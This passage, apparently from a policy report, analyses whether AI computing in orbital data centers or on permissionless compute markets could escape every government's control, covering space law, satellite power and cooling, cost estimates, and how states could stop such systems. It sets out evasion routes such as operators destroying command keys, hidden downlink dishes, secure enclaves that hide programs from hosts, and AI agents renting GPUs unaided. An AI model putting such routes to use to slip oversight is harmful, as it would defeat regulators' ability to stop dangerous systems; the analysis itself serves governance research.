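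The second reading describes the law better. An Indian court can't seize the satellite, as Sharma says, but it couldn't seize a server in Virginia either. In both cases it can fine the company's Indian business, order Indian firms to stop paying the company, or ask the United States for help. Orbit leaves foreign regulators worse off mainly if the satellite replaces a data center that would otherwise have been in their own country.

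American courts do not have this difficulty, because they can order SpaceX to produce the data on its satellites, and the company's engineers can retrieve it remotely.

### A digital flag state

Operators worry instead that too many countries' laws might apply at once. Joseph Yaffe proposes a solution in Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026). He is the chief operating officer and chief legal officer of Aetherflux, an American startup that plans to run computers in orbit. In his example, a New York bank sends its fraud detection model to a satellite, which twenty minutes later is over a country under American sanctions. A cautious compliance officer might ask whether the bank has just exported the model to that country, and Yaffe thinks the answer is currently "maybe".

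He proposes that regulators read Article VIII as covering a satellite's data as well as its hardware. They would treat an American-licensed satellite as American soil for privacy and export control, wherever it was. Other countries' data laws would apply only at the ground stations where data goes up or comes down, not when the satellite passes overhead. To qualify, an operator would have to prove cryptographically that nobody had tampered with the hardware and that no foreigner could access it.

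The part about passing overhead is sound and hardly needs a new rule. Article II already denies the country below sovereignty over the satellite's path, so the satellite's position gives that country no additional legal authority. If American export rules leave the bank in doubt, the US government can amend them. It could also treat data on American satellites as domestic data for its own purposes. Calling a satellite "soil" is risky because Article II forbids claims to territory, but jurisdiction over an object is not a territorial claim, and states have exercised this kind of jurisdiction over ships for centuries.

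The rule about ground stations is the weak point, because it would require other countries to give up authority they now claim. If an American satellite processed a German patient's records for a service sold in Germany, European regulators would have no reason to think the GDPR stopped applying while the data was in orbit. The United States could adopt the digital flag for itself, but it could not make other countries recognize it. The comparison with ships does not support the rule, because a flag state's authority over a ship on the high seas does not stop another country from regulating what the shipping company sells in that country.

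Yaffe's company would also benefit from the rule, because it could tell banks and hospitals that they need to satisfy only one government. That doesn't make him wrong about the problems the present uncertainty causes. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, and no business could follow the data law of each country its satellite crossed.

Sharma wants nearly the opposite, with rules that depend on what a system does and not on where it is or who registered it. He calls this functional neutrality. International law would require builders to put monitoring software into the hardware, so that regulators could check from the ground whether a satellite was obeying privacy law. He would also have the United Nations set aside certain orbits as an "International Data Commons" that no nation or company could control. Sharma's monitoring relies on secure hardware, which Yaffe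 would use to prove that outsiders are kept out. Sharma's plan would also need a treaty that the states with the most satellites have little reason to sign.

A digital flag would concentrate authority in the state of registry, so it would not help someone escape every government. The choice of state would matter more, so owners might look for a lenient register, as shipowners do, although only a launching state may register a satellite.

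### A nation in a CubeSat

In October 2016 Igor Ashurbeyli, who had run a Russian maker of air defense systems, announced the founding of Asgardia, which he called the first space nation. Hundreds of thousands of people signed up online. In November 2017 an American rocket took off from Virginia carrying Asgardia-1, a satellite about the size of a loaf of bread. The satellite held half a terabyte of files that citizens had uploaded, including family photographs. Asgardia promoted it as the nation's territory in space and planned to keep its citizens' data there.

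Asgardia-1, a small data haven in orbit, had a weaker legal position than Sealand, which was outside Britain's three-mile limit when Roy Bates occupied it. The satellite launched from American soil on an American rocket, which made the United States a launching state regardless of Asgardia's claim to be a nation. No government has recognized Asgardia, so it could not be a state of registry. Even a recognized state could not have made the satellite its territory, because a state has jurisdiction over its space objects but cannot acquire any part of the space they occupy. The satellite burned up in the atmosphere in 2022.

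### Swarm's unlicensed launch

In January 2018 the American company Swarm Technologies launched four satellites on an Indian rocket without its government's permission. Each was about the size of a thick paperback and was built to relay short messages from sensors in remote places. The FCC had refused to license them in December 2017 because it feared that they were too small for the US military's tracking network to follow reliably and might collide with something.

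The FCC found out and withdrew permission for Swarm's next satellites. In December 2018 the company agreed to pay $900,000, to accept closer oversight and to notify the agency before future launches. Michael O'Rielly, an FCC commissioner, thought the penalty was probably too small to deter anyone but that the bad publicity might. Swarm later obtained a license for 150 satellites, and SpaceX bought it in 2021.

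The U.S. government's refusal did not stop Swarm, which launched its satellites from another country, but the government still had leverage over the company afterward. Swarm's founders were in California, and they could not sell a service to American customers without approval from the agency they had defied. The fine was minor compared with the possible loss of future licenses, which would have been fatal to an operator that wanted thousands of satellites. A company that needed only the four satellites already in orbit, and had no American customers or staff, would have had less to fear.

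### Satellites with no registration or a new owner

Roughly one in ten satellites launched since 1957 is missing from the UN register, usually because a government was slow or careless. An unregistered satellite has no state of registry, so no state can claim jurisdiction and control over it under Article VIII. It is the closest equivalent in orbit to a stateless ship, but this gives its owner little freedom. The launching states remain liable for it and must still register it, which they can do years late. The owner's home country must still supervise the satellite under Article VI, and can give the owner orders under its ordinary laws.

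Other states gain no right to board an unregistered satellite, and its owner keeps their property rights. But the owner loses the clearest basis for one government to object if another interferes with the satellite.

Selling a satellite after launch complicates the question of which state is responsible for it. If an American company sells a working satellite to a buyer in a country that took no part in the launch, the buyer's country cannot become the state of registry, because the Registration Convention allows only launching states to register a satellite. The United States would keep formal jurisdiction over a satellite operated by people in another country, and would stay liable for damage they caused. The buyer's government would probably be the "appropriate" state required to supervise them.

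States have dealt with this by agreement. In 1998 Intelsat, then an intergovernmental organization, transferred several satellites in orbit to New Skies, a company based in The Hague. The Netherlands later told the United Nations that it did not consider itself a launching state but accepted responsibility for the satellites and had jurisdiction and control over them. In 2007 the UN General Assembly recommended that states report such changes of owner and supervisor. The recommendation is not binding, so a buyer's government could ignore it to hide a transfer. Hiding a transfer is harder for the seller, at least in the United States, where a company needs the FCC's approval to transfer a satellite license and where export rules can treat handing a satellite in orbit to a foreigner as an export.

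The hardest case is a satellite launched from the sea. Between 1999 and 2014, the company Sea Launch launched commercial satellites from a converted oil platform in the Pacific. If a private company launched its own rocket from its own platform on the high seas, with no government involved, someone reading the treaties literally could argue that the satellite had no launching state, and therefore no state able to register it.

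Sea Launch did not test the argument, because the United States licensed its flights. Boeing was the leading partner, and American law requires American companies to get a license for a launch anywhere in the world. A venture that wanted to use the gap would need owners and engineers from countries that had not joined the Outer Space Treaty, since Article VI would require any member state to supervise them. It would also need its own orbital rocket, and only about a dozen countries have ever built one.

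## Orbital data centers: what they need from Earth and how they could be stopped

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of satellites, used mainly for general computing, especially for AI. A state can be legally responsible for one and still be unable to stop it. Whether an orbital data center is out of reach therefore depends on the third and fourth premises of the escape argument, that no state can stop it and that it can keep running without things that states control. It generates its own electricity and sheds its own heat, so nobody can stop it by cutting a power cable or turning back a fuel tanker.

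### Sunlight, heat and laser links

Most of the planned systems would use a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, which passes close to both poles and roughly follows the line between day and night on the ground. Earth's bulge at the equator turns the plane of the orbit once a year, which keeps it facing the Sun. A solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a cost analysis by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

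Sunlight near Earth carries about 1,360 watts per square meter. Commercial silicon cells turn about 20 percent of that into electricity, or 272 watts, so a megawatt of computing needs about 3,700 square meters of cells, roughly two-thirds of an American football field. A real array has to be larger because some of its area holds no cells, wiring and heat waste some of the power, and cheap cells lose about 8 percent of their output each year in orbit. An array needs about 8,100 square meters to still deliver a megawatt after five years, based on Forethought's figures for panels like those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites.

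Heat is harder to deal with because space has no air or water to carry it away. A satellite can shed heat only as infrared radiation, and the Stefan-Boltzmann law, P = εσT⁴, gives the amount. P is the power radiated by each square meter, ε is the emissivity (how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator), σ is a constant equal to 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, or 27°C, and an emissivity of 0.9, each square meter of surface radiates about 410 watts. A flat panel radiates from both sides, so radiating a megawatt takes about 1,200 square meters of panel.

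The panel also absorbs heat from the Sun and from Earth. Forethought puts this at 137 watts per square meter for a panel with reflective white paint. That is probably too low, because its formula uses the paint's absorption rate for sunlight, 9 percent, for Earth's infrared as well. A surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well, and correcting for this adds almost 50 watts per square meter. With the correction, a megawatt needs just under 1,600 square meters of radiator.

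SpaceX has published enough about its planned satellite, AI1, to check these results. *Starmind*, the project's website, lists a wingspan of 70 meters and an average computing load of 120 kilowatts, with peaks of 150. Quartz reported that the satellite's solar panels will produce 150 kilowatts at 250 watts per square meter, which implies 600 square meters of panels, or 4,000 per megawatt. That is close to the result of the simple calculation but half the area that Forethought's assumptions require. Either SpaceX expects its panels to age more slowly, or it accepts that each satellite will have less power as it gets older.

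AI1's radiator looks small. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Unveiled Their First ‘AI Satellite’* (2026) gives its area as 110 square meters, or about 730 square meters per megawatt at peak load, less than half the calculated area. A hotter radiator can make up the difference because the heat it sheds rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If all the heat leaves through those 110 square meters, the radiator has to run at about 60°C under the average load and about 75°C at the peak. Forethought thinks the coolant can be no hotter than about 40 to 60°C, since AI chips run hotter than their coolant and slow down at around 85°C. AI1 therefore seems feasible but has little margin, and it may be able to hold its peak load only briefly.

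One AI1 satellite has roughly the computing capacity of one data center rack. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that SpaceX's first version would use an adapted form of NVIDIA's 72-GPU Rubin rack. *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) reported that NVIDIA unveiled a version of the Rubin platform on December 1 that it had redesigned with SpaceX for use in space. Matching the New Carlisle campus would take about 8,600 AI1s at their average load. A larger structure could hold more computing than a single AI1. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a long chain of computing nodes and solar panels with 2 to 20 megawatts of computing, but nobody has built anything like it in orbit.

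Satellites in these systems exchange data by laser. Existing commercial laser links carry between 1 and 100 gigabits per second, which is plenty for inference. Training a large model across many satellites needs far more, as does training across nodes at sea. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google design in which each link would carry about 10,000 gigabits per second. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so the satellites would have to fly close together. The design has 81 of them in a cluster two kilometers across, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. Google's team has sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction across a laboratory bench. No one has flown so many satellites in a formation that tight, and Forethought expects orbital data centers to do only inference at first.

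Starmind's satellites would send results by laser to Starlink satellites, which would relay them by radio to what SpaceX's application, as quoted by the FCC, calls "authorized earth stations". Starmind's customers would therefore depend on Starlink's radio licenses and ground equipment. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026), an engineering paper, also proposes using one set of satellites for computing and another for reaching users.

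### What has reached orbit

The orbital computers launched so far are tiny. In November 2025 the American startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram test satellite carrying one NVIDIA H100. In May 2025 the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched 12 satellites for China's Three-Body Computing Constellation. Those satellites have since run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

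Google launched the first test satellite of its Project Suncatcher on October 1, 2026. It is about the size of a refrigerator and carries four of Google's own AI chips. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* that the chips can run for only 15 minutes at a time before they have to cool down. Lemire (2026), in *Google’s first orbital data center is in orbit*, puts the satellite's solar power at one kilowatt, about a thirtieth of what Panthalassa expects from its next wave-powered node. Google plans about a year of experiments.

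The planned constellations are thousands of times larger. Shi and Christensen (2026) collected the companies' figures in May for *To ODC or not to ODC*, a Secure World Foundation article.

| Project | Country | In orbit | Planned satellites | Planned altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Starmind | US | none | up to 1 million | 500–1,002 km |
| Starcloud | US | 1 (by May 2026) | 88,000 | 600–850 km |
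| Blue Origin, Project Sunrise | US | none | 51,600 | 500–1,800 km |
| Three-Body | China | 12 | 2,800 | 500–1,000 km |
| Google, Suncatcher | US | 1 | 81 (reference design) | about 650 km |

Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, filed its plan with the FCC in March 2026. SpaceX should fly its first AI1 prototypes in early 2027 and begin volume production later that year, according to Notebookcheck. But Shi and Christensen note that SpaceX told investors in its stock market filing that the technology was unproven and that delays to Starship, the giant rocket it is developing, could hold up deployment.

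SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a filing with the FCC, gives an example layout for a million satellites. About half of them would fly at a shallow angle to the equator instead of in sun-synchronous orbit. They would pass through Earth's shadow on every orbit, so they would need batteries or would have to pause computing.

About half of the satellites would also fly between 946 and 1,002 kilometers up, where radiation is much stronger. Google's team fired a proton beam at its Trillium AI chip and found that the memory began to malfunction after a dose of 2,000 rad, a unit of absorbed radiation, though no chip failed permanently from the accumulated dose in tests up to 15,000 rad. At 550 kilometers, a chip with good shielding would absorb 750 rad in five years. Forethought estimates that at 800 kilometers it would absorb 1,000 to 2,000 rad every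 year, so its memory might become unreliable within two years. SpaceX could add shielding, which is cheap compared with the chips but makes each satellite heavier to launch.

### Forethought's cost analysis

Elon Musk said in January 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Forethought tested that claim by comparing the cost of a gigawatt of computing over five years in six scenarios, three on Earth and three in orbit. It held the price of the servers constant at $25.6 billion, so the differences come from power, cooling, buildings, satellites, launches and repairs.

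The three versions on Earth cost between $36.8 billion and $42.5 billion. The cheapest runs on its own solar panels, with gas turbines for backup. The orbital versions cost $48.2 billion if launch costs $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. Launch currently costs about $1,500 per kilogram. The two cheaper orbital scenarios also assume that engineers can make the servers and cooling equipment lighter, by 17 percent in one and 54 percent in the other.

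Launch prices that low depend on Starship. Forethought estimates that launching on a Starship used only once would cost about $475 per kilogram. Reusing only the lower stage ten times would reduce this to $228, and reusing both stages ten times would reduce it to $93. SpaceX has caught and reflown the lower stage, but when Forethought published its analysis in May, it had neither caught nor reflown the upper stage. No competitor is close to matching Starship, and China's comparable rocket, Long March 9, is not due to fly until 2030 at the earliest.

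Forethought expects repairs to be the largest disadvantage. Technicians can't replace failed chips in orbit as they do on Earth, so each failure also leaves that chip's share of the solar panels and radiators unused. Forethought assumes that 9 percent of the chips fail each year, based on Meta's experience with a large cluster on the ground, and adds 38 percent to the cost of everything except the chips. The true failure rate in orbit is unknown. Cooling accounts for only 2 to 5 percent of the total cost in the model, though many critics consider it the fatal problem. This estimate assumes radiators at least 13 times lighter for the same heat than those on the International Space Station, and no one has flown such radiators on this scale.

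Glenn Canales, a satellite industry analyst, is much less optimistic. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) reviewed four independent cost models, which put computing in orbit at about one and a half to more than three times its cost on the ground. He discloses that he used to work at Viasat, which opposed SpaceX's license. Forethought's own estimate, at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, is already about 1.3 times the cost of its cheapest option on Earth, so the disagreement may be largely about how soon launch prices will fall. Google's team is more cautious than Forethought about the timing, and thinks launches could cost less than $200 per kilogram by about 2035 if SpaceX flies around 180 Starships a year.

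American regulators have cleared about 145 Starship launches a year. Forethought estimates that these would put half a gigawatt of computing into orbit each year. If AI1 is as light as SpaceX claims, at 70 kilowatts per ton, they would carry about 1.5 gigawatts. SpaceX aims for 100 gigawatts a year, which it says would take thousands of launches. Forethought concludes that orbit will probably hold no meaningful share of AI computing before 2030 but could take much of the new capacity in the following decade. This forecast leaves out the possibility that AI transforms the economy first.

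Forethought raises two concerns about governance. The first is that AI developers might exploit unclear jurisdiction in orbit to avoid rules that apply to data centers on land. The second is that cheap orbital computing would depend on SpaceX, which now runs its own AI laboratory, so a single company could control both the rockets and some of the most capable models. Depending on SpaceX would also make it harder to escape every government, because SpaceX is an American company with its factories and launch sites in the United States.

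### How long a constellation would last

An orbital data center carries its own power supply but still needs other things from Earth. The estimates below are for satellites like AI1 and assume that each is cut off from only one supply at a time.

| Needed from Earth | What happens without it | How long before that |
|---|---|---|
| Ground links and customers | The chips run, but nobody on the ground can use them | immediately |
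| Commands and tracking data | Collision forecasts go out of date, faults go unfixed | days for forecasts, probably months for serious losses |
| Launches and replacement satellites | Computing capacity shrinks as chips and panels wear out | about a tenth lost in the first year, over a third in five |
| Propellant | Satellites drift and can no longer dodge debris | about five years |

The estimate for commands is the least certain. Starlink satellites already avoid collisions automatically, and each maneuvers to do so 35 to 40 times a year, or about every ten days. They still depend on people and radars on the ground to predict other objects' paths, and those predictions lose accuracy within days. SpaceX moves its satellites even when the chance of a collision is extremely small, so a satellite that missed several maneuvers would usually survive. Google's clusters, with satellites 100 meters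 apart, would have less room for error unless the satellites could steer by measuring one another's positions.

An operator can shorten this period by programming its satellites to shut down if they receive no valid command for a set time. A government could make such a timer a condition of a license. The timer would also be a safeguard if an operator lost control of its satellites. But a defiant operator could remove it before launch or with a software update.

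If 9 percent of the chips fail each year, 83 percent still work after two years and 62 percent after five. Solar panels that lose 8 percent of their output a year would produce 66 percent of their original power after five years, so power and working chips would decline at about the same rate. The operator can send new AI models to a satellite by laser, but new chips require a new satellite, and they all come from factories on Earth.

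The thrusters on Starlink satellites have a rated life of five years, and nobody refuels them. At 500 kilometers, a satellite without propellant falls back to Earth within a few years, but at 1,000 kilometers it can stay up for decades or longer. Its computers might keep working for part of that time, though nobody could steer it.

Keeping a constellation at full size requires many replacement launches. To maintain a fleet equal to New Carlisle on a five-year replacement cycle, SpaceX would have to launch about 1,700 AI1 satellites a year, enough to fill around 25 Starships. A million satellites on the same cycle would require nearly eight launches a day.

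The case for the fourth premise is therefore slightly stronger in orbit than on the open sea. A wave-powered node and a satellite can both run for about five years on one set of chips, but the satellite never has to come into port. Its replacement has to leave from a launch site, though, and few countries can launch one.

### What the licensing state can do

The easiest way to stop an orbital data center is to order its operator to switch it off. Operators must be able to command their satellites, so they can obey at once, as Anthropic did when it received the export control letter in June 2026. If SpaceX refused, American police could enter its control rooms. Operators normally protect commands with secret keys, and a government that gained control of the keys and the staff who use them could switch off the whole constellation from the ground. A data center at sea with a crew on board would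 be harder to stop this way.

An operator that meant to resist could move its keys and staff abroad, or destroy the keys after telling its satellites to ignore further commands. The government would then have to cut the satellites' communication links. This would be easy for Starmind, because its traffic passes through Starlink, which belongs to the same company. Shi and Christensen found that other American projects also planned to send most of their data through communications constellations such as Starlink, which gives them a similar weakness. Washington could order the constellation's owner to reject a resisting operator's traffic even if it could not reach that operator's staff.

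Withdrawing a license is slower. It would make the operator's radio transmissions illegal and probably scare off customers and lenders, but it would not physically stop anything and does not cover lasers. The FCC can also limit a system before it grows. According to Canales, the agency has accepted SpaceX's debris-prevention plan only for satellites below 600 kilometers, while SpaceX's example layout starts at 686 kilometers. SpaceX will need further approval before it can build most of what it has described.

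A government could shut down a large commercial service by closing ground stations, because such a service needs many big antennas at fixed, registered sites. Closing stations works less well against a few determined users. A constellation with laser links between its satellites can send data down anywhere, so one working station in a friendly country may be enough. A dish small enough to put on a roof can receive all the text that a full rack of chips produces, and a government might not find every hidden dish.

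Refusing launches takes longest to have an effect, because a constellation would still have about nine-tenths of its computing after a year without replacements. It works better for preventing a constellation from being built. The Federal Aviation Administration can refuse a launch license to any American company, and large constellations currently have no substitute for Starship. A small project can look for a rocket abroad, as Swarm did, and could still run many copies of a large model. A dozen satellites the size of AI1 would be enough for that and would weigh only about 25 tons.

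The United States could also destroy an American satellite as a last resort. No other country would have grounds to treat that as an attack, but the debris could damage other countries' spacecraft, and the United States might have to pay for the damage.

### What other states can do

A state that did not license the satellites can do little to stop the service outside its own territory. A small country can refuse permission for Starlink antennas, forbid its banks and companies to pay for orbital computing, and fine the operator's local office, but the service would continue everywhere else. It can also close any ground station it hosts, but this matters only if the operator has few others.

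Operators can prepare for this by spreading their stations across many host countries. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a policy institute at the University of Virginia, notes that China is building tracking and command stations through partnerships in Africa, South America and other regions. To isolate a Chinese constellation, the United States would have to persuade many governments to close their stations, and those inside China would remain. The United States already has almost no peaceful way to stop the Three-Body satellites. Beijing could still order them shut down, so they do not support the premise that no state can stop them.

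Jamming drowns out radio signals with noise. Medium-sized powers can do it, but it works only within range of the jammer. Russia tried to jam Starlink over Ukraine in 2022, but SpaceX largely overcame this with software that hopped between frequencies. Forethought describes a more effective campaign by Iran in 2026, which combined radio jamming with false navigation signals. At its worst, more than 80 percent of the data was lost. SpaceX reduced the losses to about 10 percent in some areas but never restored full service.

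Those cases suggest that a state can make an orbital data center unreliable for people on its territory, but it would have much more trouble stopping one altogether. Jammers near the users do not affect the laser links between satellites, and the operator can send its data down to another country. Text also survives poor connections fairly well, because a computer can resend whatever gets lost.

A hostile state may do better by attacking the ground network's computers. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers broke into the ground system of the satellite company Viasat and disabled thousands of modems across Europe without damaging the satellite. Such an attack costs little and creates no debris, and the victim may struggle to prove who was responsible. But operators can repair or replace ground equipment, so the interruption might last only days or weeks.

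Physical attack is the most drastic option. The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed their own satellites in missile tests, but none has shot down another country's. Forethought estimates that an anti-satellite missile costs tens of millions of dollars, while the satellite it hits may cost only a few million. Even at $10 million a missile, shooting down the 8,600 AI1s needed to match New Carlisle would cost $86 billion, and no country is known to have nearly that many missiles. A small constellation, or a single satellite running a dangerous model, would be a much easier target. Satellites are hard to hide because governments and amateurs track them from the ground, and an AI1 with its panels open would be 70 meters wide.

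Debris makes such an attack dangerous to everyone, including the attacker. In 2007 China destroyed an old weather satellite about 860 kilometers up and created more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track, many of which were still in orbit years later. A similar strike against Starmind would scatter fragments through altitudes that China intends to use for its own computing satellites. Enough collisions could set off a chain reaction, known as Kessler syndrome, in which fragments break up more satellites and make whole bands of orbit unusable. Forethought worries most that a reckless government with few satellites of its own, and so little to lose, could threaten to release debris on purpose.

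Some newer weapons avoid this problem. China, Russia and the United States are developing spacecraft that can approach a satellite and disable it at close range, and American military intelligence believes China is also working on high-powered microwaves that would damage electronics without breaking the satellite apart. These weapons still have to attack satellites one or a few at a time, and the operator can launch dozens of replacements together. Forethought therefore thinks the defender has the advantage when the constellation is large, but notes that a determined attacker could invest enough to overcome it.

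The risk of war may deter an attacker more than the cost does. Starmind would be American property under American jurisdiction, and the United States has nuclear weapons. Because Starmind would send its data through Starlink, which armies also use, the American government could easily mistake an attempt to cut off the data center for the start of a wider attack on military communications. A government would probably accept that risk only if it believed the computers threatened its survival, or if it was already at war.

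A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many satellites at once, both by damaging their electronics directly and by leaving a belt of radiation that degrades satellites passing through it. It would endanger other owners' satellites as well as the target. In the Starfish Prime test of July 1962, the United States exploded a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometers above the Pacific. The radiation damaged several satellites, including Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite, which the United States had launched less than three months earlier.

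## Permissionless compute markets and who can be held to account

A data center at sea or in orbit usually has one company in charge of it. A permissionless compute market runs on machines in ordinary buildings, but no single company is in charge of them. An order like the one that shut down Fable 5 in June 2026 needs a recipient, and it is not obvious who that would be on such a network.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, groups permissionless compute markets with networks that pay people in tokens for contributing energy or bandwidth. The first premise of the escape argument, that some networks belong to no state, is true of these markets only in the sense that nobody owns the rules of an open-source network, since every machine on it has an owner. The second premise, that no state has legal authority over these networks, is false because each machine is in a country and subject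 to its law. The third premise, that no state can stop the computing, still has to be examined.

### One rental on Akash

Akash is a market for computing time that keeps its records on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies. Operators called validators check each new batch of entries, called a block, and vote on it. Each validator's vote is weighted by the amount of Akash's token, AKT, that it and its backers have locked up as a stake.

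Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes a rental from start to finish. The customer, or tenant, writes a file listing the software to run, the processors and memory it needs, and the highest acceptable price. The tenant then posts a request to the blockchain with a deposit of at least about 5 ACT, credits worth about a dollar each. The deposit goes into escrow, an account that the network's software controls. An order then stays open for about five minutes.

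Providers run programs that watch for orders and usually bid within two minutes. Each bid requires a deposit, partly for security, which the provider gets back when the bid closes. In the documentation's example, three providers bid 9,000, 8,500 and 9,200 millionths of an ACT per block, and the tenant takes the cheapest. Akash adds a block about every six seconds, so the winning price comes to about $5.10 an hour. Accepting the bid creates a lease, and the blockchain records the price and both sides' account addresses.

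The tenant then sends the provider a fuller set of instructions, which never goes on the blockchain. The provider downloads the software and starts it, usually within a minute. From then on, the escrow account pays the provider each time a block is added to the chain. The rental ends when the tenant closes it, when the deposit runs out or, rarely, when the provider closes it. Any unspent deposit returns to the tenant.

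Tenants can buy ACT with a credit card on Akash's website, or get it by destroying AKT. Each card purchase automatically buys AKT on the open market and destroys it to create the ACT (Javed, 2026, *Q1 2026 Report*). Providers can convert the ACT they earn into AKT at the current price.

No official at Akash Network approves the tenant, the provider or the program. But anyone can look up which account rented from which provider, and the network publishes each provider's internet address and GPU models. These records give a government a good starting point for finding the machine behind a lease. Identifying the tenant is harder, because an account is a string of characters rather than a name.

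The public cannot see what the program does, though the provider might. Own Your Mind, a newsletter that reviews decentralized AI projects, has warned that Akash providers could in theory inspect the programs they host. In the second quarter of 2026, Akash's developers worked on a remedy called confidential computing, which runs each program in a secure enclave, according to Polkachu's *Core Engineering* (2026), a funding proposal on a site that tracks the network's votes. The provider would then be less able to see and report what a program does, but could still unplug the machine.

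### io.net, Golem and Bittensor

| Network | What the customer buys | Who matches work to machines |
|---|---|---|
| Akash | time on a provider's machine | a public auction on a blockchain |
| io.net | time on one machine or a group | one company's closed software |
| Golem | time on a provider's machine | the two parties' programs, directly |
| Bittensor | mostly results, such as a model's answers | contests with rules that each organizer sets |

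io.net's hardware comes from more than 138 countries, but a single company runs the software that decides which job goes where. Own Your Mind's *Distributed hardware, centralised control* (2026) reported in June that io.net had added two payment systems, Stripe and x402, so that AI agents can rent GPUs and pay for them without a person involved. Stripe is an ordinary payment company, so it gives a government one more business to call.

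On Golem, the provider's program advertises a machine, the customer's program advertises a job, and the two programs negotiate directly, without a central auction. They use a blockchain mainly for payment, so fewer steps leave a public record than on Akash.

Bittensor pays people for work that others have scored. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 active subnets in March 2026, each devoted to one kind of task, such as generating text or predicting how proteins fold. A subnet has up to 256 participants, divided into miners, who do the work, and validators, who score it. The network creates new tokens and gives 41 percent of each subnet's share to miners, 41 percent to validators and 18 percent to the subnet's owner. Customers can run their own programs on miners' computers only in the few subnets whose task is to rent out machines.

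### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Promoters often describe these networks as permissionless, decentralized, anonymous and unstoppable, as if one property implied the rest. A network is permissionless if anyone can join it without approval. It is decentralized if it keeps working when any one participant fails or leaves. It is anonymous if nobody can connect an account to a person, and unstoppable if no state can shut it down.

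io.net is largely permissionless for owners of GPUs but not decentralized, since the market depends on one company's software. Render, a network that rents out graphics processors, has about 15,670 registered operators and so spreads its hardware widely, yet it decides who may join. 

Bitcoin Fog offered anonymity without decentralization. It was a mixing service, which pools many people's bitcoin to hide where each payment came from. Roman Sterlingov ran it from 2011 until 2021, when American agents arrested him in Los Angeles after using public records to trace early payments to him. A federal appeals court has since upheld his conviction. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the judges accepted both the forensic evidence linking him to the service and the government's case for trying him in Washington, D.C.

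Tornado Cash, another mixer, is the closest thing to an unstoppable service. Its core consists of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that nobody, including their developers, can change or delete, so they will run as long as Ethereum does. They kept running after the United States sanctioned them and prosecuted the developers, whose names were well known.

Ethereum keeps running when it loses any one validator, because all its validators repeat the same small calculation. No compute market has this protection. An AI model on Akash, for example, runs on a particular provider's machine and stops when somebody switches that machine off.

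### How concentrated the networks are

The newsletter Own Your Mind scored 14 compute networks on a 20-point scale for who runs the machines and whether anyone may join. Flux, which had about 7,000 machines in 67 countries, came first with 16. Golem scored 14, Akash 12 and io.net 10, and Render came last with 6. The newsletter devised the scale itself, and its author discloses holding the tokens of Akash, Golem and Render. The list leaves out Bittensor.

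Blockchain records give a more direct measure of Akash. Valopers' *Overview of Akash*, a dashboard from December 2025, showed 100 active validators, with the three largest holding 21 percent of the stake. A blockchain of this type stops producing blocks if validators with more than a third of the stake stop taking part. Given the sizes of the largest validators, at least six would have to stop taking part to halt Akash.

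*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined two years of records from all 64 Bittensor subnets then active, and control appeared highly concentrated. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets together held a majority. Stake also predicted a miner's earnings much better than the miner's quality score did.

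Those figures probably exaggerate the problem because they include miners, who do the work and need little stake, which makes validators look richer by comparison. Among validators alone, the top 1 percent still held a median of 66 percent of the stake. The data also end in February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it divides rewards among subnets. Both researchers work for FLock.io, a rival project. But one person can own many wallets, which would make real control more concentrated than the records show.

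### Can a court sue a network?

American courts have dealt with this question in financial cases. The protocol bZx let people trade cryptocurrency with borrowed money. In 2021 its founders handed control to the holders of its token, who voted on changes as a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), later called the Ooki DAO. One founder said the move would make the business "future-proof" against regulation.

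The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates such trading, sued the DAO in September 2022. The DAO had no office, so the agency delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. In December William Orrick, a federal judge in San Francisco, accepted this method of delivery. He held that the DAO could be sued under California law as an unincorporated association, a group of people acting together for a common purpose.

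Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so on June 8, 2023, Orrick entered a default judgment holding that it was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act. He fined it $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered it to shut down its website.

A default judgment is weak authority because the court hears only one side. Commissioner Summer Mersinger, a member of the agency, also objected to the underlying theory that people could be treated as members of the association because they had voted. But another judge of the same court later went further in one respect. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, in November 2024, the judge refused to dismiss claims that three investment firms were general partners in a DAO they had allegedly helped to run. General partners are personally liable for what the partnership owes.

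Token holders run Akash in much the same way. In a vote that ended on November 2, 2026, they agreed to move the AKT token to Solana, a much larger blockchain (Daodu, 2026, *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain*). Holders of about 60 million tokens voted in favor. If the market broke an American law, a court could plausibly treat active voters as an association, and the blockchain lists their accounts.

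### Tornado Cash and Roman Storm

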